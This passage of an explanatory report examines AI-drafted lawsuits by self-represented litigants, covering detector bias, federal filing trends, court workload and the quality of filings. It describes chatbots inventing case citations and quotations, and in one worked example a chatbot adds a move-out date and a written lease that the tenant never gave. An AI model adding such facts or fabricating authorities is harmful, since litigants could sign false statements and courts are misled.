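About half of Santa Clara County residents speak a language other than English at home, so a detector that works badly on second-language English would be a particular problem there. The best-known evidence is from Stanford HAI. Its 2023 article *AI Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* describes a test of seven detectors on 91 essays students wrote for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, although they were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18.

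Detectors that measure predictability are especially prone to this mistake because people with a limited English vocabulary tend to choose common words in common orders, and a language model assigns high probabilities to that kind of text. Trained classifiers like Pangram 4 don't depend on predictability as directly, and their average false positive rates are far lower than those of the 2023 detectors. But the rate for a small group can be high even when the average is low. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of second-language writers and they make up 4% of a test set, they add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate.

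The share of Santa Clara's litigants who learned English as adults can't have changed nearly enough between 2024 and 2026 to explain the rise in the county's estimate from 19% to 72%.

But someone who would once have struggled to write a complaint in English can now write it in Vietnamese and ask a chatbot to translate it, or write it in poor English and ask for corrections. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 55% of human essays after a language model made minor corrections, and 94% after it rewrote them while keeping the original content. The rewritten essays aren't strictly false positives, because AI chose many of the words, but every fact and argument in them could be the writer's own.

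The same study also found that Pangram flagged only 8% of 50 short stories that people wrote from scratch, following plans made by an AI. It flagged 92% of documents that AI wrote from detailed human plans. Pangram would therefore probably flag a complaint if a tenant worked out her own claim and had a chatbot put it into good English. It probably wouldn't flag one in which she put a chatbot's legal theory into her own words, even though a judge might have more reason to worry about that complaint.

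### The Georgetown objections

*Pro Se Automation* ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,600 federal complaints. Georgetown Law's response to the study criticizes AI detection as a research method and warns against repeating the approach in state courts. The Stanford study used a different method in state courts, and it answers some of these objections better than others.

The strongest objection is that detectors lose accuracy when researchers apply them to a new field, and the benchmark that the federal study relied on included no legal text. The Stanford team agrees that this is a problem, and the range from 10% to 98% is more dramatic evidence of it than anything in the Georgetown piece. PhantomDocket addresses the objection directly by measuring the detectors on legal filings.

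Georgetown also objects that Pangram is a proprietary black box. Calibration helps here too, because it requires only the scores and not an explanation of them, but it must be repeated when the company releases a new version. *The New Pro Se* (2026), another study of federal courts, avoids this problem by building its own measure from features of writing style and setting the threshold on complaints from before generative AI.

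The Stanford study only partly addresses false positives among second-language writers. These errors are unlikely to explain the overall trend, given the rise over time. Calibrating on a mixed group of old filings corrects for the group's average error, but the error rate for a particular minority within it, such as second-language writers, may still be much higher.

The remaining technical objections concern missed AI text. Georgetown cites one study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, and another in which accuracy fell on documents that mixed human and machine writing. Real filings with fake citations probably include many mixed documents, so PhantomDocket should represent them better than unedited chatbot text would. It can't represent people who disguise their drafts, because they are also the most likely to check their citations. But missed AI text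 makes the estimates too low, so these objections are no reason to think the rise in Santa Clara is exaggerated.

Georgetown's larger fear is that detection in state courts would misidentify who is filing and why. Court records show whether a lawyer filed a complaint, so Stanford's split between represented and self-represented litigants doesn't depend on a detector. But even a well-calibrated detector can't show people's reasons, such as whether a tenant used a chatbot because she couldn't afford a lawyer or because she never thought of hiring one.

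### Why an estimate for a group is no evidence against one person

In the two invented cases earlier, a detector flags 350 of 1,000 complaints. With a false positive rate of 5%, about 32 of the flags are mistakes, or one in eleven. With a rate of 20%, about 157 are mistakes, or nearly half. The prevalence formula gives the right share of AI-drafted complaints in both cases because it subtracts the expected number of mistakes from the total flagged. But it doesn't identify which flags are mistakes, so a court that acted on individual flags would still wrongly accuse about 32 people in the first case and 157 in the second.

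The error rate for one person may also be far from the average. A tenant might have learned English at thirty, or taken her phrasing from a library handbook that resembles a chatbot's prose. A judge has rarely seen anything else she wrote, so usually can't compare the complaint with her normal style. Even Pangram's 0.3% false positive rate on general test documents would mean 30 false flags for every 10,000 complaints that people wrote themselves, and that rate comes mostly from writing that is much easier to classify than a complaint.

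A judge can't tell from the 72% for self-represented litigants in Santa Clara whether the plaintiff used a chatbot either, because the figure would be the same if she had researched and written the complaint herself. Even a correct flag wouldn't prove that anything in the complaint is false. To check that, a judge or the landlord's lawyer would have to look up its citations, compare its claims with the lease and the bank records, and ask her about the facts.

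## Is AI bringing more people without lawyers to court, and what does it cost the courts?

In federal courts, almost twice as many people a year now sue without a lawyer as before ChatGPT. Chatbots probably caused a good part of that increase, though no study has proved it. The published statistics don't show whether the same has happened in Santa Clara and San Francisco, because they don't separate plaintiffs who had lawyers from those who didn't.

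### New lawsuits, or old ones written differently?

The flagged complaints in Santa Clara could come from people who would not otherwise have sued, people who would have sued without a lawyer anyway, or people who would once have hired a lawyer. If the tenant with the missing deposit uses a chatbot instead of a lawyer, the court still gets one case, but the tenant is now self-represented.

In California, a chatbot might also move a case out of small claims court. A person without a lawyer who would have claimed $6,000 there might learn from a chatbot about the penalty for bad faith and add it to her claim. A simple small claims case then becomes a harder one on the regular civil docket.

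*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) models the choice between hiring a lawyer and suing alone. In the model, a person hires a lawyer if the expected improvement in the result plus the value of the work saved is at least the lawyer's price. Suppose a lawyer would cost the tenant $5,000, improve her expected result by $3,000 and save her work that she values at $2,500. The lawyer is worth $5,500 to her, so she hires one. If a chatbot would save her $1,000 worth of that work when she sues alone, the lawyer is worth only $4,500 to her, so she doesn't hire one.

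The same saving can also lead someone to sue who otherwise wouldn't. Another tenant has a weaker claim and can't find a lawyer at a sensible price. He expects to win $1,500 on average, but suing would take $2,000 worth of effort, so he sues only once the chatbot has cut the effort to $1,000. In the model, the self-represented share rises by roughly the size of the saving multiplied by the density of people near the point where a lawyer is just worth the price. The biggest increases should therefore come in types of case where many people were already close to going without a lawyer.

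If the number of self-represented cases rises and the number of represented cases doesn't fall, most of the increase is probably new lawsuits rather than cases that lawyers would otherwise have filed.

### What California counts

The Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026) covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Plaintiffs across the state filed 660,097 limited civil cases and 299,534 unlimited ones, both up more than 7% from the year before. Santa Clara's court received 155,916 filings and San Francisco's received 82,648, but those totals include criminal charges and traffic tickets.

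The council also publishes civil filings for each county, but its report lists no table that separates litigants with lawyers from those without. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Research and data* page, 2024–25 is the latest year available, and each annual report gives county detail only for its most recent year. A researcher could use old reports to assemble total civil filings for the two counties from 2019 to mid-2025. The published statistics don't show how many people sued without a lawyer in either county between 2019 and 2026.

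A yearly count from the courts' own files could supply much of it, and would be more useful here than a better detector.

Small claims court is an exception. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 77,487 cases there across the state in 2024–25, but none of them had to draft a complaint.

Total filings are a poor measure of how many people without lawyers AI is bringing to court. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, civil cases in state courts nationwide rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, said administrators don't know whether AI is responsible. She suspected that it might be, because contract cases were rising while injury and real estate cases were not, and she saw nothing in the economy to explain it. But she noted that debt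 collectors file many contract cases and could be using AI themselves.

AI probably doesn't explain the 2023 jump. State civil filings grew by more than 10% that year, but Shah and Levy found AI text in only 1% of that year's federal complaints. Debt suits are a more likely cause, and they also make the more recent California figures harder to interpret. Legal Newsline reports that, according to the legal data company Lex Machina, the Los Angeles and Orange County superior courts received more civil lawsuits in 2025 than in any year since 2016. Consumer debt collectors contributed to that surge.

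### The rise in federal courts

Federal records do show who had a lawyer. Shah and Levy, of MIT and the University of Southern California, used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one defective product. *Pro Se Automation* has the same figures and appears to be another version of their paper, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

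They also drew 200 complaints at random from each calendar year from 2019 to 2026, 1,600 in all, and ran them through Pangram. The table shows both sets of results.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Complaints flagged by Pangram (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, average | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
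| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| 2026 | – | – | 18.0% (early 2026) |

The 18% figure for early 2026 represents 36 of 200 complaints, so the true rate of flagged complaints could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The full sample of 1,600 includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented litigants. It leans toward lawyers' complaints because it comes from an archive that attorneys, journalists and researchers fill with documents they have looked up. Georgetown Law's response wrongly describes all 1,600 as self-represented filings, which would make 18% look low next to Santa Clara's 72%.

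Nearly all the growth comes from plaintiffs. Cases where only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases where only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The number of cases filed with a lawyer stayed roughly level, so if some plaintiffs stopped using lawyers, others must have started. The simpler explanation is that most of the additional plaintiffs would not have sued before.

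The rise is also too widespread for a new clinic or a lenient judge in one district to explain. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual total from 2005 to 2022.

Vermont is the clearest example of how AI can bring in new cases. Its federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, but received 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants who had waited a long time for a decision on an application, such as for a green card, and wanted a judge to order the immigration agency to decide. Online groups had circulated instructions for filing these suits in Vermont because it had a fast docket. One widely shared guide described how its author had Microsoft Copilot write the petition and then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. AI was only part of the cause, because these people also had a real grievance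 and instructions to follow. The national increase is almost the same without Vermont.

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts because they are generally cheaper and less demanding than federal ones. That reasoning is weaker for California, where filing fees are comparable to the federal fee of $405 and a complaint has to state facts for every element of a claim.

### Could something other than AI explain the rise?

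Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the increase. Everyone in the country gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so they can't compare districts that had chatbots with similar districts that didn't yet have them. They can only make comparisons with earlier years, and something else that changed between 2023 and 2025 could have caused the increase. The data also don't show which plaintiffs used AI.

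The paper's introduction disclaims any causal finding, but its conclusion describes a "technology-driven" increase. Georgetown Law objects to the causal claim and offers three other explanations: an upward trend that began before ChatGPT, household debt, and reduced federal enforcement of the law.

**The earlier trend.** Self-represented and represented filings both started to rise in 2021, after a dip during the pandemic. In a second federal database that Shah and Levy used, which gives somewhat higher shares throughout, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, then returned to 14.1% in 2022. So the increase before ChatGPT only restored the old level. The share then rose to 14.9% in 2023, 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025, well beyond what a recovery would explain.

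Georgetown's argument is stronger for 2023. Self-represented filings that year were about 4,200 above their long-run average, or roughly 1.7% of all cases, while Pangram flagged only 1% of complaints. Some of the flagged complaints must have come from lawyers or from people who would have sued anyway. Even allowing for AI text that the detector missed, AI drafting probably explains only a small part of the first year's increase. By 2025 the additional cases were about 7% of the total and the flagged share was 10.5%, so there was enough AI drafting to account for them, though that doesn't show that the new plaintiffs were using it.

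**Household debt.** Americans owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and lower-income borrowers were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Georgetown reasons that people who can't pay their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would mean more defendants without lawyers, but in federal court their number fell. Most debt suits go to state courts anyway, as the California figures in *One-Sided Litigation* suggest.

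*The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. If hardship had led more plaintiffs to do without a lawyer, that share should have grown. The number of people with waivers did rise because the whole group grew so much, but people who paid the fee account for about three-quarters of the growth.

Georgetown also points out that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots. This is good evidence that a severe recession can lead more people to go to court without lawyers. The country had no recession between 2023 and 2025, so to explain the recent rise, a slower build-up of debt would need to have had at least as large an effect in less time.

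**Federal enforcement.** The biggest single increase came in 2025, after a new administration took office in January. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had dismissed or scaled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70% of its attorneys. If agencies stop suing on people's behalf, some of those people may sue for themselves. A staff attorney at Minnesota's federal court reported 50% more filings from people outside prison starting around March 2025.

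This explanation fits the timing of that year's jump and the growth in civil rights and consumer credit cases. But it can't explain the earlier three-point rise in the self-represented share in fiscal year 2024. *The New Pro Se* also found increases in contract, injury and real property cases, most of which have little to do with either agency. The retreat from enforcement probably added to a rise that was already under way.

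### What the types of case can show

Shah and Levy put more weight on where the growth occurred. They sorted 86 case categories into two groups by how often people had gone without lawyers before ChatGPT. The "simple" group, with high self-represented shares, includes civil rights (51%), foreclosure (31%) and employment (18%). The "complex" group, with low shares, includes insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). After 2022 the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one.

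Before ChatGPT, 63% of the simple cases belonged to categories for which the federal courts publish a standard complaint form, and none of the complex cases did. Shah and Levy report the pattern we would expect if a chatbot helps most where a well-organized account of the facts gets a case started, and least in patent or securities cases, where the plaintiff needs months of evidence-gathering and expert witnesses.

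Georgetown responds that different people bring the two kinds of case. Patent holders earn $256,000 a year on average and can pay lawyers even in a weak economy, so economic hardship would produce the same pattern as AI. This is a reasonable argument about patents, but the complex group also includes appeals over disability benefits for people with very low incomes. *The New Pro Se* found that the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell.

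A more serious problem with the comparison is that categories growing at the same rate can look very different on a graph. If every category's self-represented share grew by half, the line for a category at 30% would climb steeply to 45%, while the line for one at 4% would rise to 6% and look flat.

The number of self-represented cases seems to have grown by similar percentages in the simple and complex groups. Shah and Levy report court papers per court and per case for each group, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of cases per court. In the simple group, the average court went from about 49 new self-represented cases a quarter before AI to about 92 in the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 88%. In the complex group, it went from about 12 to about 22, or 80%. The complex group includes the immigration suits that filled Vermont's docket, which may account for part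 of its growth. Even so, the contrast between the two groups is weaker evidence for AI than the graph suggests.

The timing is the better evidence. The share grew faster in 2024 and faster still in 2025, as more people used chatbots and the models improved, and none of the rival explanations accounts well for both years. Together, the evidence makes it likely that some of the flagged complaints in Santa Clara come from people who would not have sued before.

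### More cases, and more papers in each

A docket is a court's running list of what happens in a case, with an entry for each motion, response, order or hearing date. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to cases in 54 of the 94 federal districts. They counted entries in the first 180 days after filing, and only for cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended in December 2025. Otherwise, recent cases would seem shorter than old ones only because the slow recent ones hadn't finished.

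By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court than before AI. The average increase since ChatGPT's release was only 64%, because most of the growth came in 2025.

Before AI, the average court had about 61 new self-represented cases a quarter with 16.9 entries each, or some 1,030 entries in total. In the second quarter of 2025, it had about 114 cases with 23.3 entries each, or some 2,650 in total. The increase in cases alone would have raised the total by 87%. In the complex group, entries per court rose by 82%, almost entirely because there were more cases, as entries per case only went from 19.0 to 19.2.

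Cases in the simple group did grow, from 16.4 entries each to 24.3. A chatbot can write a motion as easily as a complaint, so a litigant who once would have run out of energy can now keep filing. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a father who used ChatGPT to help write his many motions and objections in an international custody dispute. Neither parent had a lawyer, and the case went from a federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court, where he won a ruling in December 2025. His filings added to several judges' work, but at least some of them were worth considering.

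Despite the extra papers, cases don't take longer. The share that finish within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic, and they end in roughly the same ways. Either judges and their staff are getting through more work in the same time, or many of the extra entries need little attention. We can't tell which from the data, because a one-line request for more time and a 40-page motion each count as one entry.

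### What courts and defendants say it costs

Federal judges have been the most alarmed. GigaLaw's *AI-Generated Legal Filings Creating Burdens for Court System* summarizes reports from judges that AI-assisted filings are clogging their dockets. One judge called the problem "an existential threat to the federal courts". According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, people without lawyers file about a third of the roughly 342,000 new federal suits and appeals each year. That is double Shah and Levy's share, probably because it includes prisoners, who have long filed in large numbers without lawyers. Prisoners' cases also contribute to judges' impressions of their dockets.

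State court officials sound less certain. David Slayton, who runs the Los Angeles court, told Law360 that the court was struggling with a spike in filings over several years, and that vacancies had left each judge with nearly 900 cases a year. He didn't attribute the spike to AI. Robinson said some state courts are keeping up and others have backlogs.

California as a whole doesn't look short of judges by the state's formula. The Judicial Council of California estimated that the trial courts needed 1,968 judicial officers in 2024–25, and they had the equivalent of 2,039. But the formula uses average filings over three years, so it is slow to reflect a sudden surge. It's unclear whether San Francisco's court is falling behind, because it reported incomplete data on the cases it finished.

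The Judicial Council of California's *Court operational metrics* page compares each case type's share of filings with its share of staff time. Felonies take up a much larger share of staff time than of filings, and minor infractions a much smaller one. The page does not make this comparison for cases with and without lawyers, so nobody can calculate how many hours or dollars a California court spends on an AI-drafted complaint.

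Defendants' lawyers complain mostly about time. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Self-represented federal suits under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, rose by 69%.

Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans, report a similar increase. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) describes suits full of invented citations and discredited arguments. In *Coe Discusses Surge of AI-Generated Lawsuits in Mortgage Servicing* (Stinson, 2026), Loren Coe, who defends servicers, says a determined opponent without a lawyer can be "time consuming and difficult".

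Jonathan Kolodziej, another defense lawyer, says in Bradley's *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits* (2026) that a court could easily reject a claim that was "chicken scratch", but a plausible one with citations needs a proper answer. He doesn't think the results have changed much, since his clients have usually followed the law, but they still have to pay to show it. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess each suit early to control costs.

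These lawyers know the cases well, but they see them from one side, and their firms earn fees from such suits. None gives an average cost per case. When the plaintiff is right, the defendant's legal bill also results from its own conduct, as it would if the tenant's landlord kept her deposit without a reason.

### Is it fair to call these litigants a burden?

Georgetown Law objects to the word. It says Shah and Levy blame people for using the one resource they can afford, without showing that AI has weakened those people's cases. It also says corporate users deserve more of the attention, especially debt collectors, who could use AI to file in bulk and win by default.

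Shah and Levy use "burden" to mean only the work that cases create for a court, whether or not the plaintiffs have good claims. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990, so time spent on one case leaves less for others, many of which also involve people without lawyers. A court needs to know how much work is arriving, and it can measure that without accusing anyone of misusing the courts.

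But Georgetown is right that counting only self-represented filings gives a lopsided picture. Cases in which both sides have lawyers have also grown, from 18.2 entries in the first 180 days to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. There are far more of these cases, about 193,000 a year on long-run average, so 4.3 more entries in each would add about 830,000 entries a year. The growth in self-represented cases, counting both their number and their size, adds about 570,000. These figures are rough because they apply one quarter's data from 54 districts to the whole country, but they suggest that lawyers account for at least as many of the new entries as people without lawyers do.

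A self-represented litigant's motion may still take a judge longer to handle than a lawyer's. Federal judges have to read self-represented litigants' filings charitably and look past technical defects, which can mean working out what legal argument the litigant meant to make.

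## How good are the filings, and what goes wrong in them?

Chatbots have made many filings by people without lawyers easier to read, but whether the filings are better in other ways is much less certain. According to KQED, Pfefferkorn cautions that signs of AI in a document don't show whether it is good or bad. The evidence comes mostly from judges (most of them federal), opposing lawyers and laboratory tests of AI-written briefs.

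A good filing has at least four qualities: a story the reader can follow, facts that support a legal claim, real authorities (statutes and past cases) that support the argument, and a requested remedy that a court might plausibly grant.

A filing can do well on one of these and badly on another. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma whom a judge fined over AI hallucinations. He is still preparing for trial on his claim that the school illegally removed him after he complained about the treatment of female athletes.

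### Can a reader follow the story?

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told MIT Technology Review that she is seeing "better-drafted pleadings", the documents in which each side sets out its case. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that she now gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones litigants wrote themselves, some of which were handwritten and close to gibberish. Kim reports that many other judges also find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

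Litigants benefit too. Braswell says she can probably help them a little more when she understands their argument. People also seem better prepared in person. They used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence, but now they answer confidently because they have rehearsed with a chatbot.

Braswell's account is believable, but it has a selection problem. She recognizes AI use partly from the prose, so she may credit AI with the clear filings and overlook its use in some muddled ones. She also uses AI to vet documents, and a judge who likes the technology less might describe the same filings differently.

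A filing made of clear sentences can still be bad as a whole. In September 2026, three Florida appeals judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to generate "frivolous, scattershot arguments", as Wilkins reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (2026). Chatbots make it easy to add arguments, and an inexperienced litigant may not know which ones to cut.

In *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, Mohamed and Curran (2026) warn businesses to expect well-written filings and settlement demands even where the claims have no factual or legal support.

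### Do the facts support a legal claim?

Suppose the tenant with the missing deposit first writes this paragraph herself:

> I rented the house on Willow St almost 3 years and when I moved out in June they never gave me my 6000 back. I called like ten times and the manager hung up on me. Its not right because I had the whole place cleaned and they know it.

She asks a chatbot to turn it into a paragraph for a breach of contract claim:

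> On June 30, 2026, Plaintiff vacated the premises she leased from Defendant under a written agreement. Defendant holds Plaintiff's security deposit of $6,000. More than 21 days have passed, and Defendant has neither returned the deposit nor provided an itemized statement of deductions. Defendant thereby breached the agreement, causing Plaintiff damages of $6,000.

The second version is far easier to use. A judge can see at once who owes what to whom, and the chatbot has added the 21-day rule, which the tenant may never have heard of. But a plaintiff suing for breach of contract has to allege that she met her own obligations under the contract or had an excuse for not meeting them. Neither version includes this allegation, so the landlord's lawyer could file a demurrer.

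One sentence would fix this, and it is printed on the court's own form for breach of contract claims, so a tenant who used the form would not have had to think of it. If she drafts freely with a chatbot instead, the prose is better, but nothing ensures that the sentence is included.

The chatbot also cut details that mattered. The cleaning was the only hint that she had met her obligations under the lease. The ten calls and the manager who hung up were her only evidence of bad faith, which she needs for the penalty of up to $12,000. They read like venting, so an edit for formal tone would probably remove them. The new version also adds two details she never gave, the exact day she moved out and the written lease. If she rented month to month without a written lease, she is about to sign a false statement.

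Better drafting can't supply missing facts or give a court jurisdiction, the power to hear a case. TechSpot, summarizing a New York Times report, describes Donald Sauve of Minnesota, who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge for $275,000 with a handwritten complaint. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he returned with a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings.

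The tenant has no lawyer, so her second version should be compared with her first as well as with what a lawyer would write. The second at least names the right legal rule, while the first names none. KQED reports Ho's point that AI may be better than having no legal knowledge at all. Asking the chatbot to list the elements of her claim and match a fact to each would probably expose the gap, but she would need to know a fair amount about lawsuits to ask for that.

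We don't know how often AI-drafted complaints leave out an element, or whether they do so more or less often than complaints people write alone. Lawyers could find out by grading a sample of self-represented complaints from 2022 and 2026 without knowing which year each came from.

### Are the authorities real, and do they support the argument?

A complaint needs few or no case citations, so most of the risk of fake or misstated precedents lies in briefs and motions, where litigants must argue the law. Bloomberg Government counted more than a dozen recent self-represented suits against employers, including Dell and Fox News, in which judges warned or penalized plaintiffs for such errors in AI-generated briefs.

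*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors into five types, using examples from real court filings. The table adds a sixth, reliance on a decision that is no longer good law. The last column gives the share of planted errors that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught in the paper's tests when the model could search legal databases and the web.

| Error | Example | What it takes to catch it | Share GPT-5 caught |
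|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case | A database lookup | Over 80% |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania put one case's name next to another case's number | A database lookup | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | A brief cites page 511 for something on page 514 | A copy of the opinion with official page numbers | 53% |
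| False quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence that is not in the Supreme Court decision cited | The text of the opinion | 95% |
| Misdescribed case | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a real ruling for a rule about defamation that it doesn't contain | A careful reading of the opinion | 83% |
| Overturned case | A brief relies on a decision that a higher court has set aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case | Not tested |

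Citing a nonexistent case is the most embarrassing of these errors and the easiest to catch, because the landlord's lawyer can look up the citation and find nothing. If the case is real but misdescribed, the lawyer has to read perhaps 20 pages to discover that it doesn't help the tenant.

According to KQED, Ho has a similar concern about arguments that cite real law but that nobody should rely on. For example, California's court rules generally forbid litigants to cite appeals court opinions that the court did not certify for publication, although anyone can read them online. A chatbot that searches the web could find one about a landlord and a deposit, quote it accurately and give the tenant a case she isn't allowed to cite.

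The problem may already be shifting toward false quotations and false statements of law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes this form. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who dealt with fabricated quotations by deleting the quotation marks, which left the false statements of law in the brief as the lawyer's own words.

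### What software can check

The tenant can do the first check for free. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a tool that looks up a citation and opens the case if it finds one. The tool handles one citation at a time, while a version for developers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Neither version checks whether the case supports the argument. Citators require a paid subscription, though Free Law Project is building a free one.

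AI can do some of the reading. To measure how much, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements generated by language models about what a court had decided in a case, most of them wrong. They then ran AI checkers on 390 of the 1,300 texts.

GPT-5 found 58% of the errors when it worked from memory and 84% when it could search. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error, so a clerk who checked every flag would find nothing wrong in more than half of them. About 76% of the flags from Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Planted errors were also far more common in the test than errors are in most real briefs, so a larger share of flags would be false in practice.

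Many false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test texts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener didn't have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fake, while GPT-5 looked elsewhere and flagged 25%. So a case that a litigant or judge can't find on a free site may still exist. Free copies of opinions also often lack the official page numbers, which explains the poor result for wrong pages.

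In an earlier round of the same work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 with search caught every nonexistent case and 97% of the mismatched names, the two easiest errors to detect. A court could probably screen for invented cases now, but to screen for misdescribed ones, a person would need to read every flagged case and some unflagged ones.

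GPT-5 also needed about 15 steps per excerpt, though a typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

The table leaves out errors unrelated to citations. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points the client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these errors.

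### How many cases has Charlotin counted?

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases from around the world in which a court dealt with hallucinated material. The Stanford team used the same database to calibrate its detectors.

The quarterly figures fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in April he had told NPR the rate was still increasing. He blamed the problem on AI being "just too good — but not perfect", presumably because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

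The fourth-quarter figure is probably too low, because cases reach the database late. Subtracting this year's cases from the total leaves 944 from before 2026. Adding the 462 from the first quarter makes 1,406 by the end of March, but OPB reported just over 1,200 in early April, so up to 200 of those cases were probably still missing then. The drop of about 19% from the first quarter to the third is better evidence of a real decline, although the third-quarter figure may also rise.

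The most recent American figures on the split between lawyers and self-represented litigants come from Vaquill, a legal AI company that downloaded the database on October 12, 2026. It counted 1,492 American entries. A lawyer was involved in 587, and about 20 named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, which leaves roughly 885, or 59%, for self-represented litigants.

A year earlier, Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers, a self-represented share of 58%. Over the next year, the number of cases grew more than fivefold, but that share hardly changed. Liu and colleagues write that it has risen steadily every year, but any rise in this one must have been small.

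Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample. Half of the 34 cases with an identified tool involved ChatGPT, which means many of these lawyers made their mistakes with the same product the tenant would use.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The database shows how often judges noticed a hallucination and wrote about it. Charlotin says it does not track all fake citations or all AI use in court.

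Charlotin's database can include only the written decisions about fake citations that Charlotin finds, so its count can change even if the number of fake citations doesn't. For example, if 1,000 briefs each cited a fake case, 400 might go unchecked and another 200 might be in lawsuits that settle before the judge rules. In 250 more, the judge might notice the fake citation, ignore it and decide the motion on other grounds. That would leave 150 written decisions that discuss the fake citation. The database's count could triple if judges began checking every citation next year, or fall if they grew tired of writing about the subject.

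Nobody knows how many briefs people draft with AI, so we also can't calculate a rate. If the count fell by a fifth while AI use doubled, each brief would have become much safer, but the improvement would be modest if AI use stayed the same.

Comparing the two groups is risky for the same reason. Self-represented litigants account for 59% of the American entries but were involved in only about 17% of federal civil cases in 2025, so they appear in the database several times as often per case as lawyers do. Some of this gap must be real, since they rely on AI more and few of them can pay for a legal database. But judges may have more reason to write about a lawyer's fake citation, because lawyers have professional duties, and that would make the gap look smaller than it is. Opposing lawyers may also check a self-represented litigant's brief more suspiciously than another lawyer's, which would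 make the gap look larger. We can't tell which effect is stronger.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Braswell worries that an outsized focus on hallucinations could distract from bias and access to justice, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Both reactions are reasonable given how few cases there are next to the millions of civil cases filed each year, but the count covers only cases that judges wrote about, not all errors.

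### How often do chatbots invent cases?

A laboratory test gives a rate of hallucinated citations, because the researchers know how many citations the model produced. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

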